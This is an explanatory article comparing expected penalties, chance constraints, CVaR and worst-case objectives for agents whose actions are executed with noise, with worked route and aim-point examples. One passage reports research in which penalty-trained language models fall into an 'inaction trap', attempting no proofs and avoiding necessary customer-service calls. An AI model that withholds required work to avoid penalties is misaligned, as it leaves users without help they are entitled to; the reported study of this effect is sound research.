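# Expected penalties, CVaR, worst-case rules and limits on violation probability when actions are carried out with noise

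## What does execution noise change about a region the agent should avoid?

In planning and in reinforcement learning (training an agent by trial and error against a numerical score), a designer often wants an agent to do a task efficiently while avoiding certain regions of states. A warehouse robot should reach the far shelves without driving off the loading dock, and a plant controller should keep up the yield without letting the pressure burst a vessel. Execution noise is the random difference between the action an agent chooses and what then happens, as when a wheel slips or a valve sticks, and it can take the agent into a region it never aimed for. Without noise, the agent could pass as close to such a region as it liked. With noise, the designer has to decide how much chance of entry to accept, near which regions, and how much performance to give up to reduce that chance.

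Designers commonly make that decision in one of four ways. They can give the agent an average penalty for entering the region, cap the probability of entry, give extra weight to the worst outcomes, or plan only for the single worst outcome. These rules can lead to four different routes on the same map.

### States, policies and the penalty region

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition law and a cost. The transition law P(s′ | s, u) gives the probability that the system moves to state s′ when the agent takes action u in state s. The cost c(s, u) is the time, fuel or money used in that step. The next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, let this choice depend on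 the whole history of the run, whereas a stationary policy uses only the current state. Prashanth and Fu (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, work with randomised policies, which assign a probability to each action.

The task cost C is the sum of the step costs over a run. In the stochastic shortest path problem, the setting of Meggendorfer (2022), in *Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path*, a run lasts until the agent reaches a goal state. Other settings have no end, and there a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the cost of step t to γ^t times its face value. A designer who cares only about the average of C can find the best policy from the Bellman equation,

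V(s) = min over u of [ c(s, u) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, u) V(s′) ],

where V(s) is the lowest average cost achievable from state s and the sum runs over the possible next states. Under mild conditions it is optimal to take the minimising action in every state, so the agent needs no memory of what it has already spent. That convenience disappears under some of the risk rules.

A penalty region is a set of states that the designer wants the agent to avoid, with a penalty K for entering. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, call such states error states, end the run when the agent reaches one, and define the risk of a policy as the probability p that this ever happens, which is the violation probability. They also showed that p equals the average total penalty when a run that reaches an error state gets a penalty of 1 and every other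 run gets 0. A learning algorithm that estimates average penalties from sampled runs can therefore also estimate p.

### Replacement and displacement

Execution noise takes two main forms. With replacement noise, the system sometimes carries out a different action from the one the agent chose. In Geibel and Wysotzki's six-by-six test grid, for example, every move has a 21% chance of going in one of the three wrong directions. With displacement noise, the system carries out the chosen action with a random shift, so a steering command of 10 degrees might come out as 10.7.

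Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, defined both forms formally, though with an adversary choosing the disturbance where execution noise has chance. They compare replacement to an abrupt interruption such as a sudden push, and displacement to a constant interfering force, as when a robot is heavier than its model assumes. With chance in the adversary's place, replacement at probability q turns the transition law into

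P_q(s′ | s, u) = (1 − q) P(s′ | s, u) + q Σ ν(b) P(s′ | s, b),

where ν(b) is the probability that action b is the substitute and the sum runs over all substitutes. Displacement puts u + w in place of u, for a random w. In both cases the result is again an MDP, with the noise inside its transition law, and standard methods still apply.

Experimenters often add displacement noise to simulators that have none. *λ-models* (2023), a paper on reinforcement learning with learned models of the environment, added noise after the learner's memory had recorded the chosen action and before the simulator received it. The learner therefore had a record of its choice and saw the resulting state, but did not see the action that the simulator carried out. One version of the noise was uniform, up to 0.4 either way in the stronger setting. Another drew from a bell curve centred to one side or the other of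 the chosen action.

The form of the noise determines how risk falls with distance. In a grid world, one replaced move can send an agent over a cliff from an adjacent cell, but it takes at least two from two cells away. Risk declines more smoothly when noise displaces the agent from its target point. If the error across a straight edge is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the chance of landing on the wrong side is about 16% when the target is one σ from the edge, 2.3% at two and 0.13% at three, and it never reaches zero. If the error is instead uniform and at most 0.4, a single action aimed more than 0.4 from the edge carries no risk. Risk also accumulates over a run. An agent that takes 50 independent steps near an edge, each with a 1% chance of crossing it, has a violation probability of 1 − 0.99^50, or 39%.

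### Why a large penalty is enough only without noise

Without noise, and with a policy that does not randomise, the policy and the starting point determine whether a run enters the penalty region. The run incurs C, plus K if it enters. Once K exceeds the most that any shortcut through the region could save, every shortcut is worse than staying out. Raising K further changes nothing, because policies that stay out never incur it. The best of these policies may well run along the edge of the region, since a wider margin has no benefit.

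In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) turned this argument into a theorem. It covers cases where a mistake makes failure certain some time before it happens, so discounting reduces the penalty's weight at the time of the mistake. If the delay between the mistake and the failure has an upper bound, there is a finite threshold above which any penalty makes every optimal policy avoid failure from every state where avoidance is possible. One of their examples is a robot that loses one unit of reward per unit of time on a shelf, gains one per unit of time while falling, and breaks when it hits the floor. With a shelf of length 1, a speed of 0.2, and a fall time and discounting time scale of 1, their formula gives a threshold of about 4.4. A fall three times as long raises it to about 39, because the threshold grows exponentially with the delay.

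With execution noise, policies no longer divide cleanly into those that enter the region and those that don't. A policy that enters with probability p has an expected penalty of K·p, and if p is positive for every available policy, no finite K brings the risk to zero. A larger K only makes it worthwhile to keep a wider margin. For example, a detour that reduces task reward by 5 and lowers p from 1% to 0.1% is worthwhile once K exceeds 5/0.009, or about 556. K therefore sets how much task reward the agent will give up to reduce risk, and whoever chooses K also decides, knowingly or not, how close the agent will go to the region. Geibel and Wysotzki object to large negative rewards because the designer does not know what probability of entry will result.

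A possible exception is a system with bounded noise and a set of states in which the agent can remain safe whatever noise occurs. Massiani and colleagues expected their result to carry over to such systems. Where no such set exists, they recommended a limit on risk, and they expected that penalising failure would make the resulting policies worse at the task. Both expectations come from their closing discussion and are unproven.

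*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about agents that earn a bonus for keeping their choices random, a common device in reinforcement learning. With this bonus, the optimal policy gives every action some probability, including the fatal ones. A large enough finite penalty pushes the probability of each fatal action below any positive limit, but no finite penalty makes it zero. The theorem does not directly cover execution noise, because the randomness is in the policy rather than the execution, but the obstacle is the same.

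Their experiments also show that keeping a margin can reduce performance. In a small grid world with a cliff, a larger bonus moved the agent's most likely path away from the edge and made the trip longer. In two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and hopping on one leg, they trained agents without noise and then added uniform noise to the actions. Agents trained with a larger bonus withstood stronger noise, but the pendulum stayed further from the angle that earned the most reward, and the hopper moved more slowly or, in some training runs, learned to stand still. The loss in performance can be small. In Geibel and Wysotzki's grid world, the policy with the best average score earned 0.46, but the risk from two cells exceeded their limit of 13%. The policy with the least risk brought every starting cell under the limit and still earned 0.442.

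### The four formulations

Z is the total cost of a run, which is the task cost C, plus K if the run enters the penalty region. The four formulations below are for runs that incur the penalty at most once.

- The expected-penalty objective is to minimise the average total cost: minimise E[C] + K·p.
- A chance constraint is a cap δ on the violation probability, under which the designer minimises the average task cost: minimise E[C] subject to p ≤ δ.
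- The CVaR objective (conditional value at risk) is to minimise the average total cost over the worst fraction α of runs: minimise CVaR_α(Z), where CVaR_α(Z) = min over z of { z + E[max(Z − z, 0)] / α }.
- The worst-case objective is to minimise the largest total cost that the assumed noise can produce: minimise max Z(w) over all noise sequences w in an assumed set W.

Designers also combine these basic versions. Prashanth and Fu, for instance, minimise average cost while keeping CVaR within a limit.

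In Meggendorfer's example of CVaR, costs of 2, 5, 7, 8 and 9 have probabilities of 20%, 35%, 25%, 5% and 15%. The worst 40% of outcomes includes all of the 9s and 8s, which make up 20%, and 20 of the 25 percentage points at 7. CVaR is the average over that slice, (0.15 × 9 + 0.05 × 8 + 0.20 × 7) / 0.40 = 7.875. Shrinking the slice towards zero gives the worst case, and widening it to 100% gives the plain average.

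Three of the four formulas need a value for K in the same units as the task cost. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, accept this requirement. They ask for costs in money and interpret a robot's risk as the deposit that a certifying agency would demand from its owner before letting it operate. Geibel and Wysotzki think it inappropriate to measure an explosion and a plant's yield on the same scale when lives are at stake. A chance constraint avoids that problem, but the calculation then omits the size of the harm unless the designer sets a separate limit for each region.

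### Four routes

Suppose an agent can take one of four routes to its goal. Route A has no travel cost and a 5% chance of entering a region with a penalty of 10. Route B also has no travel cost, but it has a 0.1% chance of entering a region with a penalty of 1000. Route C has a travel cost of 6 and passes farther from the 1000-point region, with a 0.001% chance of entering it. Route D has a travel cost of 8 and no risk.

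| Route | Average total cost | Violation probability | CVaR at 5% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 | 5% | 0 + 0.5/0.05 = 10 | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| B | 0 + 0.001 × 1000 = 1 | 0.1% | 0 + 1/0.05 = 20 | 0 + 1000 = 1000 |
| C | 6 + 0.00001 × 1000 = 6.01 | 0.001% | 6 + 0.01/0.05 = 6.2 | 6 + 1000 = 1006 |
| D | 8 + 0 = 8 | 0% | 8 + 0 = 8 | 8 + 0 = 8 |

Each value in the CVaR column is the route's average penalty over all runs divided by 0.05. This works because the chance of entering the region is at most 5% on every route, so the worst 5% of runs includes every run that enters.

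The expected-penalty objective selects A, at 0.5, because frequent entry into a low-penalty region gives a smaller average penalty than rare entry into a high-penalty one, and both averages are far below the travel cost of C or D. A chance constraint of 1% rules out A, whose chance of entry is 5%, and selects B, which has the lowest travel cost of the remaining routes. B's penalty of 1000 doesn't affect this choice. CVaR at 5% selects C, at 6.2, because it multiplies the average penalty on each route by 20 but counts the certain travel cost only once. The worst-case objective selects D, at 8, because it treats any possible entry as certain, even one that happens once in 100,000 runs on route C. Majumdar and Pavone criticize worst-case planning for cars on the same grounds, since a car that must never crash would have to stay in the garage.

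Each of these choices depends on a parameter that someone has to set. If the penalty on B were 400 instead of 1000, B's average cost would be 0.4 and it would beat A under the expected-penalty objective. A chance constraint tighter than 0.1% would rule out B and make C the choice, while a constraint of 5% or looser would also allow A, which ties with B at a task cost of zero. CVaR selects C for any α between 0.5% and about 8%, D below that range and A above it. It never selects B, because B's CVaR is higher than A's at every α.

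## How close does an expected penalty let a policy go?

An agent that minimises average cost keeps moving away from a penalty region as long as each extra unit of distance reduces the average penalty by more than it adds to the travel cost. The aim-point task reduces this trade-off to one decision. The penalty region covers every position x below 0. The agent chooses an aim point at distance a ≥ 0 from the edge, which has a travel cost of a. It lands at a + ε, where the error ε is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and incurs a penalty K if it lands in the region.

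### The best margin

The agent lands below 0 with probability Φ(−a/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Its average total cost is therefore

J(a) = a + K Φ(−a/σ).

A small step outward raises the travel cost by the length of the step. It also lowers the average penalty, at a rate of (K/σ) φ(a/σ) per unit of distance, where φ(z) = exp(−z²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the bell curve. That saving shrinks as the agent moves out. The best margin is the point at which it has fallen to 1, the cost of a unit of travel. Setting φ(a/σ) = σ/K and solving for a gives

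a = σ √(2 ln(K / (σ√(2π)))).

The formula holds when K is greater than σ√(2π), or about 2.5σ. For a smaller K, even the first step outward loses more than it gains, so the best margin is zero.

| Noise σ | Penalty K | Best margin a | Violation probability | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.66 | 4.8% | 2.14 |
| 1 | 100 | 2.72 | 0.33% | 3.05 |
| 1 | 1000 | 3.46 | 0.03% | 3.73 |
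| 2 | 10 | 2.35 | 12.0% | 3.55 |
| 3 | 10 | 2.27 | 22.5% | 4.52 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 50% | 5.00 |

With σ at 1, raising K from 10 to 1000 only doubles the margin, because the margin grows with the square root of the logarithm of K. But the violation probability p drops from 4.8% to 0.03%, because the tail of a normal distribution thins quickly. Since p falls by a larger factor than K rises, the average penalty K·p also falls, from 0.48 to 0.27.

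This slow growth depends on the shape of the noise. Suppose instead that the error is uniform between −u and u. Each unit of margin up to u then lowers the average penalty by the same amount, K/(2u). The agent aims for the edge if K is below 2u and takes the full margin u if K is above 2u. The full margin removes all risk, so raising K further changes nothing, just as in a task without noise.

### More noise does not always mean more distance

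As an agent's control over its movements worsens, the margin it keeps first grows and then shrinks to zero. In the table, with K at 10, the margin grows as σ goes from 1 to 2, but it is slightly smaller at σ = 3 and zero at σ = 4. It peaks when σ is K/√(2πe), or about 0.24K, where the margin equals one σ and the violation probability is 16%. For K = 10, the largest margin is 2.42, and avoidance is no longer worthwhile once σ reaches 3.99.

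Wide noise spreads the possible landing points thinly, so moving the aim point by one unit takes few of them out of the region. At σ = 4, the first unit of margin lowers the average penalty by at most 0.997 but adds 1 in travel. So the agent does best to aim for the edge itself, which means it lands in the region half the time.

Unlike the margin, the violation probability rises steadily with the noise, because it depends only on K/σ. To keep it at 4.8% when σ rises from 1 to 4, a designer would have to raise K from 10 to 40, which would give the agent a margin of 6.65. If K stays at 10, the agent accepts more risk as its control gets worse, even though it knows exactly how noisy its movements are.

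### A charge on entry or for every step inside

The aim-point task doesn't let the agent aim inside the region. If it did, and the travel cost kept falling as the agent aimed further in, the agent could incur the entry penalty K once and then go any distance into the region, because K is the same whether the agent clips the edge or crosses the whole region.

Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023), in *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, use a model that counts entries in this way. A region produces a label only when the agent enters it, so crossing two cells of a region produces the same label as crossing one. Their "minimum-violation" path reaches the goal with the fewest unwanted labels, so a long stay in one region counts for less than brief visits to two. Without noise, their penalty multiplier is the number of extra steps the agent will take to avoid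 a region. With noise, the agent accepts a shorter detour, because the detour lowers the expected penalty only in proportion to how much it reduces the risk.

A designer can instead charge k for every step the agent spends inside the region. Suppose an agent that lands at depth d needs d steps to back out. The average penalty is then k times the average depth, counting landings outside the region as zero. Moving outward lowers this penalty by k·p per unit of distance, where p is the violation probability. At the best margin, k·p equals the travel cost of 1, so p = 1/k whatever σ is (for k ≥ 2). With k = 10, the agent accepts a 10% chance of entry and keeps a margin of 1.28σ, which is 1.28 at σ = 1 and 5.13 at σ = 4. Avoidance no longer collapses under high noise, because wider noise also makes landings deeper, which raises the penalty.

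A per-step penalty suits harm that builds up with exposure, such as damage from heat or radiation. It is a poor incentive when the harm happens on entry, because the agent can reduce the penalty by crossing the region quickly without reducing the harm.

### How large does the penalty have to be?

Several researchers have tried to calculate a penalty large enough to keep an agent out of a region, so that designers don't have to guess. Thomas, Luo and Ma derive one for systems without noise in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022). They count a state as unsafe if it is a violation or if every sequence of actions from it leads to one, as when a car is too close to a pedestrian to stop. They assume that a violation occurs within H steps of entering an unsafe state, and that the agent then stays there and receives a reward of −k at every step.

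An unsafe action can therefore earn at most the highest step reward, r_max, for H steps before the charges begin. A safe action earns at least the lowest step reward, r_min, for ever. Comparing the two discounted totals shows that every unsafe action is worse than every safe one if

k > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, k must exceed 0.11 for a delay of 10 steps and 1.73 for a delay of 100 steps. Because the penalty recurs at every later step, these values are equivalent to single penalties of about 11 and 173 at the time of the violation. The threshold grows exponentially with the delay, as in the theorem of Massiani and colleagues.

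Thomas and colleagues tested the rule on four simulated legged robots. Each agent learned a model of its own dynamics, used the model to predict ten steps ahead, and recalculated k from the rewards it had seen so far. The agents earned at least as much reward as several existing safe-learning methods, with far fewer violations. With k set by hand instead, larger values led to fewer violations but slower gains in reward.

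The bound relies on the agent always having some action that keeps it safe forever. Under execution noise there may be no such action, and the bound then guarantees nothing. In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues sketch a version for random dynamics, without experiments. An action counts as acceptable if the agent can afterwards keep its chance of a violation below some threshold, say 5%. They assume that every other action leads to a violation within H steps with probability at least q, say 50%. With a large enough k, the best policy takes an acceptable action wherever one is available.

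Their formula works only if q·γ^H is greater than the threshold, although they also state that q can't exceed the threshold. The bound is therefore usable only when the acceptable actions are much less risky than all the others. With the example values of 5% and 50%, and a delay of 10 steps, k has to exceed 1.36 instead of 0.11. Even then, the guarantee covers each action separately. An agent that stays near an edge, with a 1% risk per step and a safe way out at any time, takes only acceptable actions, but its risk accumulates over the run.

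*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) considers environments where some risk may be unavoidable. It calls a policy safe if, from every state, the policy has the lowest achievable probability of ending in an unsafe state, however high that probability is. It then looks for the smallest penalty that makes the optimal policy safe in this sense.

Of the four routes in the previous section, only D is safe by this definition. Taking C rather than D saves 2 in travel cost but adds a 0.001% chance of entry, so D is the better choice only when the penalty exceeds 2/0.00001, or 200,000. A designer who did not know which routes to compare could use a cruder bound, the largest possible saving divided by the smallest difference in risk, which here is 8/0.00001, or 800,000.

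The formula in *ROSARL* is a bound of this cruder type for a whole MDP:

K = (R_max − R_min) × T / Δ.

R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest step rewards. T, the "diameter", is the longest average time any policy takes to finish a run from the worst starting state. One policy can therefore earn at most (R_max − R_min) × T more ordinary reward than another. Δ, the "controllability", is the smallest difference in risk between any two policies, measured for each pair at the state where they differ most. If K·Δ is greater than (R_max − R_min) × T, no policy with avoidable risk can be optimal.

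The proof covers undiscounted runs that always end, where reaching an unsafe state ends the run. It also requires Δ to be above zero. Taken literally, the definition makes Δ zero whenever two policies are equally risky, such as when two safe corridors lead to the same goal, but the proof still works if Δ is defined as the smallest non-zero difference in risk.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues also claim that any smaller penalty would fail, but their example contradicts this. An agent at s0 should reach the goal s3 through s2 and avoid s1. One action leads to s2, but with probability q the agent slips into s1. The other action reverses these probabilities. From s2 the agent moves to the goal with probability 1 − q at each step and otherwise waits. Each step has a reward of −1, except a step into s1, which has a reward of −K. For slip probabilities below 50%, T is 2 and Δ is 1 − 2q, so the formula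 gives 2/(1 − 2q). Comparing the average total rewards of the two actions shows that any K above (2 − q)/(1 − q) is enough. At a 25% slip probability the formula gives 4, but any K above about 2.33 is enough. At 40% it gives 10, but any K above about 2.67 is enough. The formula is better read as giving a penalty that is certainly large enough.

No action in the same example is free of risk, so even the safe policy ends in s1 in 40% of runs when the slip probability is 40%. The best policy can also abandon avoidance, as it does in the aim-point task. With K fixed at 2.5, it heads for the goal while the slip probability is below a third. Above that it heads straight for s1, because the benefit of ending the run early outweighs the extra risk.

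In the aim-point task, risk is lowest at the greatest available distance. If a wall limits the margin to 3 and σ is 1, any K above about 226 makes the agent aim as far away as the wall allows, where its chance of entry is 0.13%. Without a wall, aiming farther away always lowers the risk, so there is no safest aim point and no finite penalty can make the agent minimize the risk.

A learning agent usually knows neither T nor Δ. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore let it estimate the penalty during training from the gap between the highest and lowest values it has assigned to any state. This shortcut treats Δ as 1, its value without noise, and relies on the gap widening each time the agent fails. They tested the method in a small grid world with one lava cell, where a random action sometimes replaced the agent's choice. As they raised the slip probability from 0 to 50%, the agent learned a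 larger penalty and took longer, safer routes. Its failure rate still rose because it started next to the lava. When they fixed the penalty by hand, small values led to unsafe policies and large ones lengthened training.

The estimated penalty also did well in a harder simulated task, in which a robot had to reach a series of goals among hazards and any collision ended the run. Agents trained with it failed far less often than agents trained with three standard methods, two of which tried to keep violations at zero. They also earned less reward. Nangue Tasse and colleagues describe the agents' routes as very risk-averse and attribute this to treating every unsafe state as equally and maximally bad.

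### Penalties that are too large or stand alone

For a planner that finds the exact optimum, a penalty can't really be too large in these tasks, because raising K has no effect once the agent chooses the least risky policy. But a learning agent has to find a good policy by trial and error, and a large penalty can reduce how much it explores.

In *Trajectory First*, Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to press a button on a box, with a penalty for touching any other part of the box. When they raised the collision penalty "significantly" (they don't give the amount), agents trained with Domino, an existing method that trains several policies to do one task in different ways, stopped touching the box entirely, and their returns fell to near zero. The paper's own method first searches over complete movements and then trains policies from the best ones. Its returns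 fell too, but every policy still pressed the button. Both methods used the same reward function and the second got much higher returns, so staying away was not the best response to the higher penalty, and Domino had failed to find a better one.

Random exploration can have a similar effect at an ordinary penalty. When Braun and colleagues added noise to the policy's parameters during training, the arm hit the box so often that the final policies tended to avoid the button. The penalty an agent receives can also be smaller than the one written into the reward function. In a maze task from the same paper, the collision penalty is 100, but they clip each step's reward to between −1 and 2, so the agent never receives a penalty larger than 1.

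When a penalty is the only training signal, inaction is the true optimum rather than a failure of learning. Without the travel cost in the aim-point task, the agent minimises K·p alone, so for any K above zero it does best to go as far away as it can. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, call this the "inaction trap" and demonstrate it with a 30-billion-parameter language model that wrote proofs in Lean, a system that checks each step. They penalised invalid steps and gave no reward for finishing a proof. The success rate fell to essentially zero in all three training runs, since a model that attempts nothing makes no errors. Adding a credit for good steps rescued one run out of three. Li and Shi warn that the exact figures are noisy at this scale, but every run with the pure penalty collapsed, and no run collapsed under any of the three signals without a penalty.

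Li and Shi got much better results when they combined a penalty with a reward for completing the task. On a benchmark where models type real shell commands, a smaller model trained this way took 0.66 harmful actions per episode, against 3.71 for a model trained on task success alone. Their success rates were 10% and 12%, a difference well within the variation across five runs. The penalised model also issued about three times as many productive commands, so it had not become passive. In simulated administration and customer-service tasks, where success was more common, the combination kept success high and brought rule violations close to zero. It did so reliably only when Li and Shi also gave credit for compliant actions and started training with a few demonstrations.

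These models could avoid every penalty by choosing the right action. An agent with execution noise can't, so even a careful attempt at the task has an average penalty that doing nothing avoids. The task reward has to outweigh that penalty. It also matters what is penalised. On an airline customer-service benchmark, Li and Shi penalised breaches of general rules such as "confirm before calling". The model soon stopped making the risky calls, even when the customer's request required them.

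## Can a large enough penalty replace a limit on the probability of violation?

A designer who wants an agent to enter a penalty region in at most 1% of runs can state that limit directly or look for a penalty K that leads to the same behaviour. In the aim-point task, such a penalty exists. When σ is 1, a violation probability of 1% requires a margin of 2.33, and an agent that minimises average cost chooses this margin when K is 37.5. Every other limit below 50% also has a matching penalty, because the best margin grows smoothly as K rises. In other tasks, no penalty will produce the best policy within the limit.

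### When a penalty and a limit agree

A constrained MDP is an MDP with a limit on the expected total of some cost. A chance constraint takes this form if entering the region ends the run, because the violation probability p is then the expected total of a cost of 1 per entry. If the run continues, the agent can enter again, and the expected total is the average number of entries per run rather than p. The cost also has to be undiscounted. Geibel and Wysotzki point out that discounting it gives a figure no higher than p, since later entries count for less.

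The usual way to handle the limit δ is to put a price λ on exceeding it. For a policy π, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = E[C] + λ(p − δ),

and λ, which can't be negative, is the Lagrange multiplier. For a fixed λ, the term λδ is the same for every policy. Minimising L therefore means minimising E[C] + λp, which is the expected-penalty objective with K = λ.

Suppose the policy that minimises this sum has a violation probability of exactly δ. It then has the lowest task cost of any policy within the limit, because every other such policy has at least as high a sum and no larger a penalty term. The multiplier also gives the rate at which the task cost falls as the limit is relaxed. At K = 37.5 in the aim-point task, relaxing the limit from 1% to 1.1% reduces travel by about 0.04.

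A penalty can also work when the best permitted policy is safer than the limit requires. In the four-route task, suppose the limit is 0.01% and both regions carry the same penalty K. Route C is the best permitted route, and any K between about 6,060 and 200,000 makes it optimal.

For every λ, the minimum of L over all policies is a lower bound on the task cost of the best permitted policy, because λ(p − δ) is zero or negative for every policy within the limit. The highest of these lower bounds is the dual value. The duality gap is the best permitted task cost minus the dual value. If the gap is zero, some penalty makes the best permitted policy optimal, possibly in a tie with others. If the gap is positive, there may be no such penalty.

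### A policy that no penalty selects

Suppose an agent can take a safe route with a reward of 0 and no risk of violation, a middle route with a reward of 4 and a 1% risk, or a risky route with a reward of 10 and a 2% risk. The limit on the probability of violation is 1.5%. The middle route is the best single route within the limit, but no penalty for violations would lead the agent to choose it.

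| Penalty K | Safe route: 0 | Middle route: 4 − 0.01K | Risky route: 10 − 0.02K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 500 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 700 | 0 | −3 | −4 |

The middle route scores higher than the risky one only if K is above 600, and higher than the safe one only if K is below 400, so no value of K makes the agent choose it. If K is below 500, the agent takes the risky route and breaks the limit. If K is above 500, it takes the safe route and gives up a reward of 4 that the designer would have allowed.

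The difficulty arises because risk has increasing returns here. The first percentage point of risk adds 4 to the reward and the second adds 6, while the penalty subtracts the same amount for each. If the first point adds more than the penalty subtracts, the second does so by a larger margin. Since the example uses rewards, each K gives an upper bound on what a permitted policy can earn, which is the highest value of reward − K(p − 0.015) over the three routes. The lowest of these bounds is 7.5, at K = 500. The best permitted route earns 4, so the duality gap is 3.5.

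Ayton and Williams (2018), in *Vulcan*, give a similar example with one decision and three actions. They limit the probability of failure to 0.004x for a plan with expected reward x, so a plan with an expected reward of 5 may fail with a probability of up to 2%. Action a2 has the highest reward within the limit, but no penalty M makes it the best action. The best action is a3, which breaks the limit, when M is below 125, and a1 when M is above 125, with the two tied at 125.

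Undurti and How (2010) had already found that large penalties gave poor solutions, even in a relatively simple problem. Their paper, *An online algorithm for constrained POMDPs*, studied planning for a team of human and robot first responders in a city. (A POMDP is an MDP in which the agent can't observe the state directly.) Their algorithm keeps the constraint separate and checks it while planning.

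A sufficiently large penalty keeps the agent within a limit on violation probability in any task with finitely many policies, provided that one of them meets the limit. In the three-route example, any penalty above 500 is enough. However, the designer can't count on getting the best of the permitted policies. Walraven and Spaan (2018) go further and write that designers can't include constraints in the reward so that the optimal policy respects them during execution, but this is too strong for a limit on violation probability.

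### Randomising between routes

An agent that may randomise can do much better than the middle route. If it takes the risky route 75% of the time and the safe route 25% of the time, its violation probability is 0.75 × 2% = 1.5% and its average reward is 0.75 × 10 = 7.5. This equals the dual value, so the gap closes.

Very little randomness is needed in general. Geibel and Wysotzki cite a result by Feinberg and Shwartz for constrained MDPs with one limit, a fixed starting state, and the same discount factor for reward and cost. In these MDPs, some optimal policy randomises between two actions in at most one state.

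The penalty alone still doesn't determine which mixture to use. At K = 500, the safe and risky routes both score 0, and so does every mixture of them, so an agent given only the penalty has no reason to prefer the 75:25 mixture to always taking the risky route. The designer has to calculate the proportions from the limit.

Whether such a mixture is acceptable depends on what the limit is for. A delivery company that wants to limit accidents across its fleet to 1.5% of runs can use it, since 10,000 runs will average about 150 accidents. A passenger would see it differently, because once the random draw has chosen the risky route, that passenger faces a 2% risk, which other passengers' safe trips don't reduce.

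*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) raises a related objection to limits on expected cost in POMDPs. The plan that is best at the start may not be the best plan for the remaining steps partway through. This can lead to undesirable behaviour in safety-critical uses, and it often makes replanning during the run ineffective. The paper adds cost limits that depend on the history, and proves that the resulting problem always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise. In the three-route example, applying the 1.5% limit again after the draw would rule out the risky route and make the middle route the best choice.

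There are also practical objections to randomised policies. Ayton and Williams prefer deterministic policies because people can interpret and repeat them more easily, and they cite earlier work arguing that randomised policies are hard to execute reliably, especially with several agents. Geibel and Wysotzki also exclude randomised policies, for efficiency and to keep the agent's behaviour predictable. Excluding randomised policies brings back the duality gap and makes the exact problem harder to solve.

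### Searching for the penalty

Geibel and Wysotzki look for a suitable penalty by solving the problem repeatedly. Their agent maximises ξV − p, where V is its expected reward, p is its risk and ξ is a weight. They start with ξ at 0, so the agent minimises risk alone, which shows whether any policy meets the limit. Then they raise ξ in small steps, and after each step the agent relearns from its previous estimates. They stop when the risk from some starting state exceeds the limit.

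If reward and risk have the same discount factor, this weighting is equivalent to a penalty of 1/ξ for entering an error state, so raising ξ lowers the penalty. In their grid world, with a 13% limit on risk, the search stopped at ξ = 0.64, which corresponds to a penalty of about 1.56 when the goal is worth 1. The resulting policy was between the least risky policy and the one with the most reward. Their main version discounted reward but not risk, so the algorithm may never converge. A version that also discounted risk found the same policy.

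Such a search can find only policies that some penalty selects. On the three routes, it would start with the safe route and lower the penalty to 500, where the agent would switch to the risky one. The risk would then be over the limit, so the search would return to the safe route, with a reward of 0. Geibel and Wysotzki call their algorithm a heuristic and don't claim that it finds the best permitted policy. Ayton and Williams add that the right penalty depends on the rewards and that no method exists for estimating it in advance, so the designer has to compute the failure probability after every attempt.

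The search does have the advantage of needing only sampled runs. Geibel and Wysotzki also used it to control a tank that feeds a distillation column, where the liquid level and concentrations had to stay within set ranges despite random inflows. An earlier method for this task assumed linear dynamics and normally distributed inflows, but theirs needs neither assumption.

### A limit that rises with expected reward

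A fixed limit can itself be a poor description of what a designer wants. Ayton and Williams use the example of an underwater vehicle collecting samples in the oceans of Europa, one of Jupiter's moons. With a strict limit, the vehicle stays far from obstacles even when the best samples are beside them. With a loose one, it goes close to them for samples that are only slightly better. They therefore let the permitted failure probability depend on the expected reward:

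p ≤ Δ(expected reward).

The function Δ never decreases as reward rises, and it is concave, so each extra unit of reward permits no more additional risk than the one before. A fixed limit is the special case where Δ is constant.

Both kinds of limit are hard to plan with, because they link separate branches of the plan. A safer action after one event leaves room for a riskier action after another, so the planner can't judge either branch alone. Ayton and Williams replace the overall limit with a test on each possible history of states and actions. If S is the product of the chances of surviving each step of a history, the history has a "sequence execution risk" of

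(1 − S)/S

if it ends safely, and 0 if it ends in failure. Averaged over all histories, this quantity equals p. For a single step with a 2% risk, for instance, it is 0.02/0.98 in the 98% of cases where the agent survives, which averages to 2%. The test compares the sequence execution risk with Δ evaluated at the history's reward, where each action counts at its average reward so that one unlucky outcome doesn't rule the action out. If every history passes, the policy as a whole meets the limit. The proof uses the concavity of Δ, which ensures that the average of the permitted risks is no higher than the risk permitted at the average reward.

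The test is stricter than necessary. Suppose a chance event, such as the weather, leads half the time to a branch with no risk and half the time to a branch with a 2% risk. The overall risk is 1%, which is within a fixed limit of 1.5%, but the test rejects the plan because it also applies the limit to histories on the risky branch, where the risk is 2%. Rejecting such plans loses some reward, but it also stops the agent from using the safe branch to justify the risky one.

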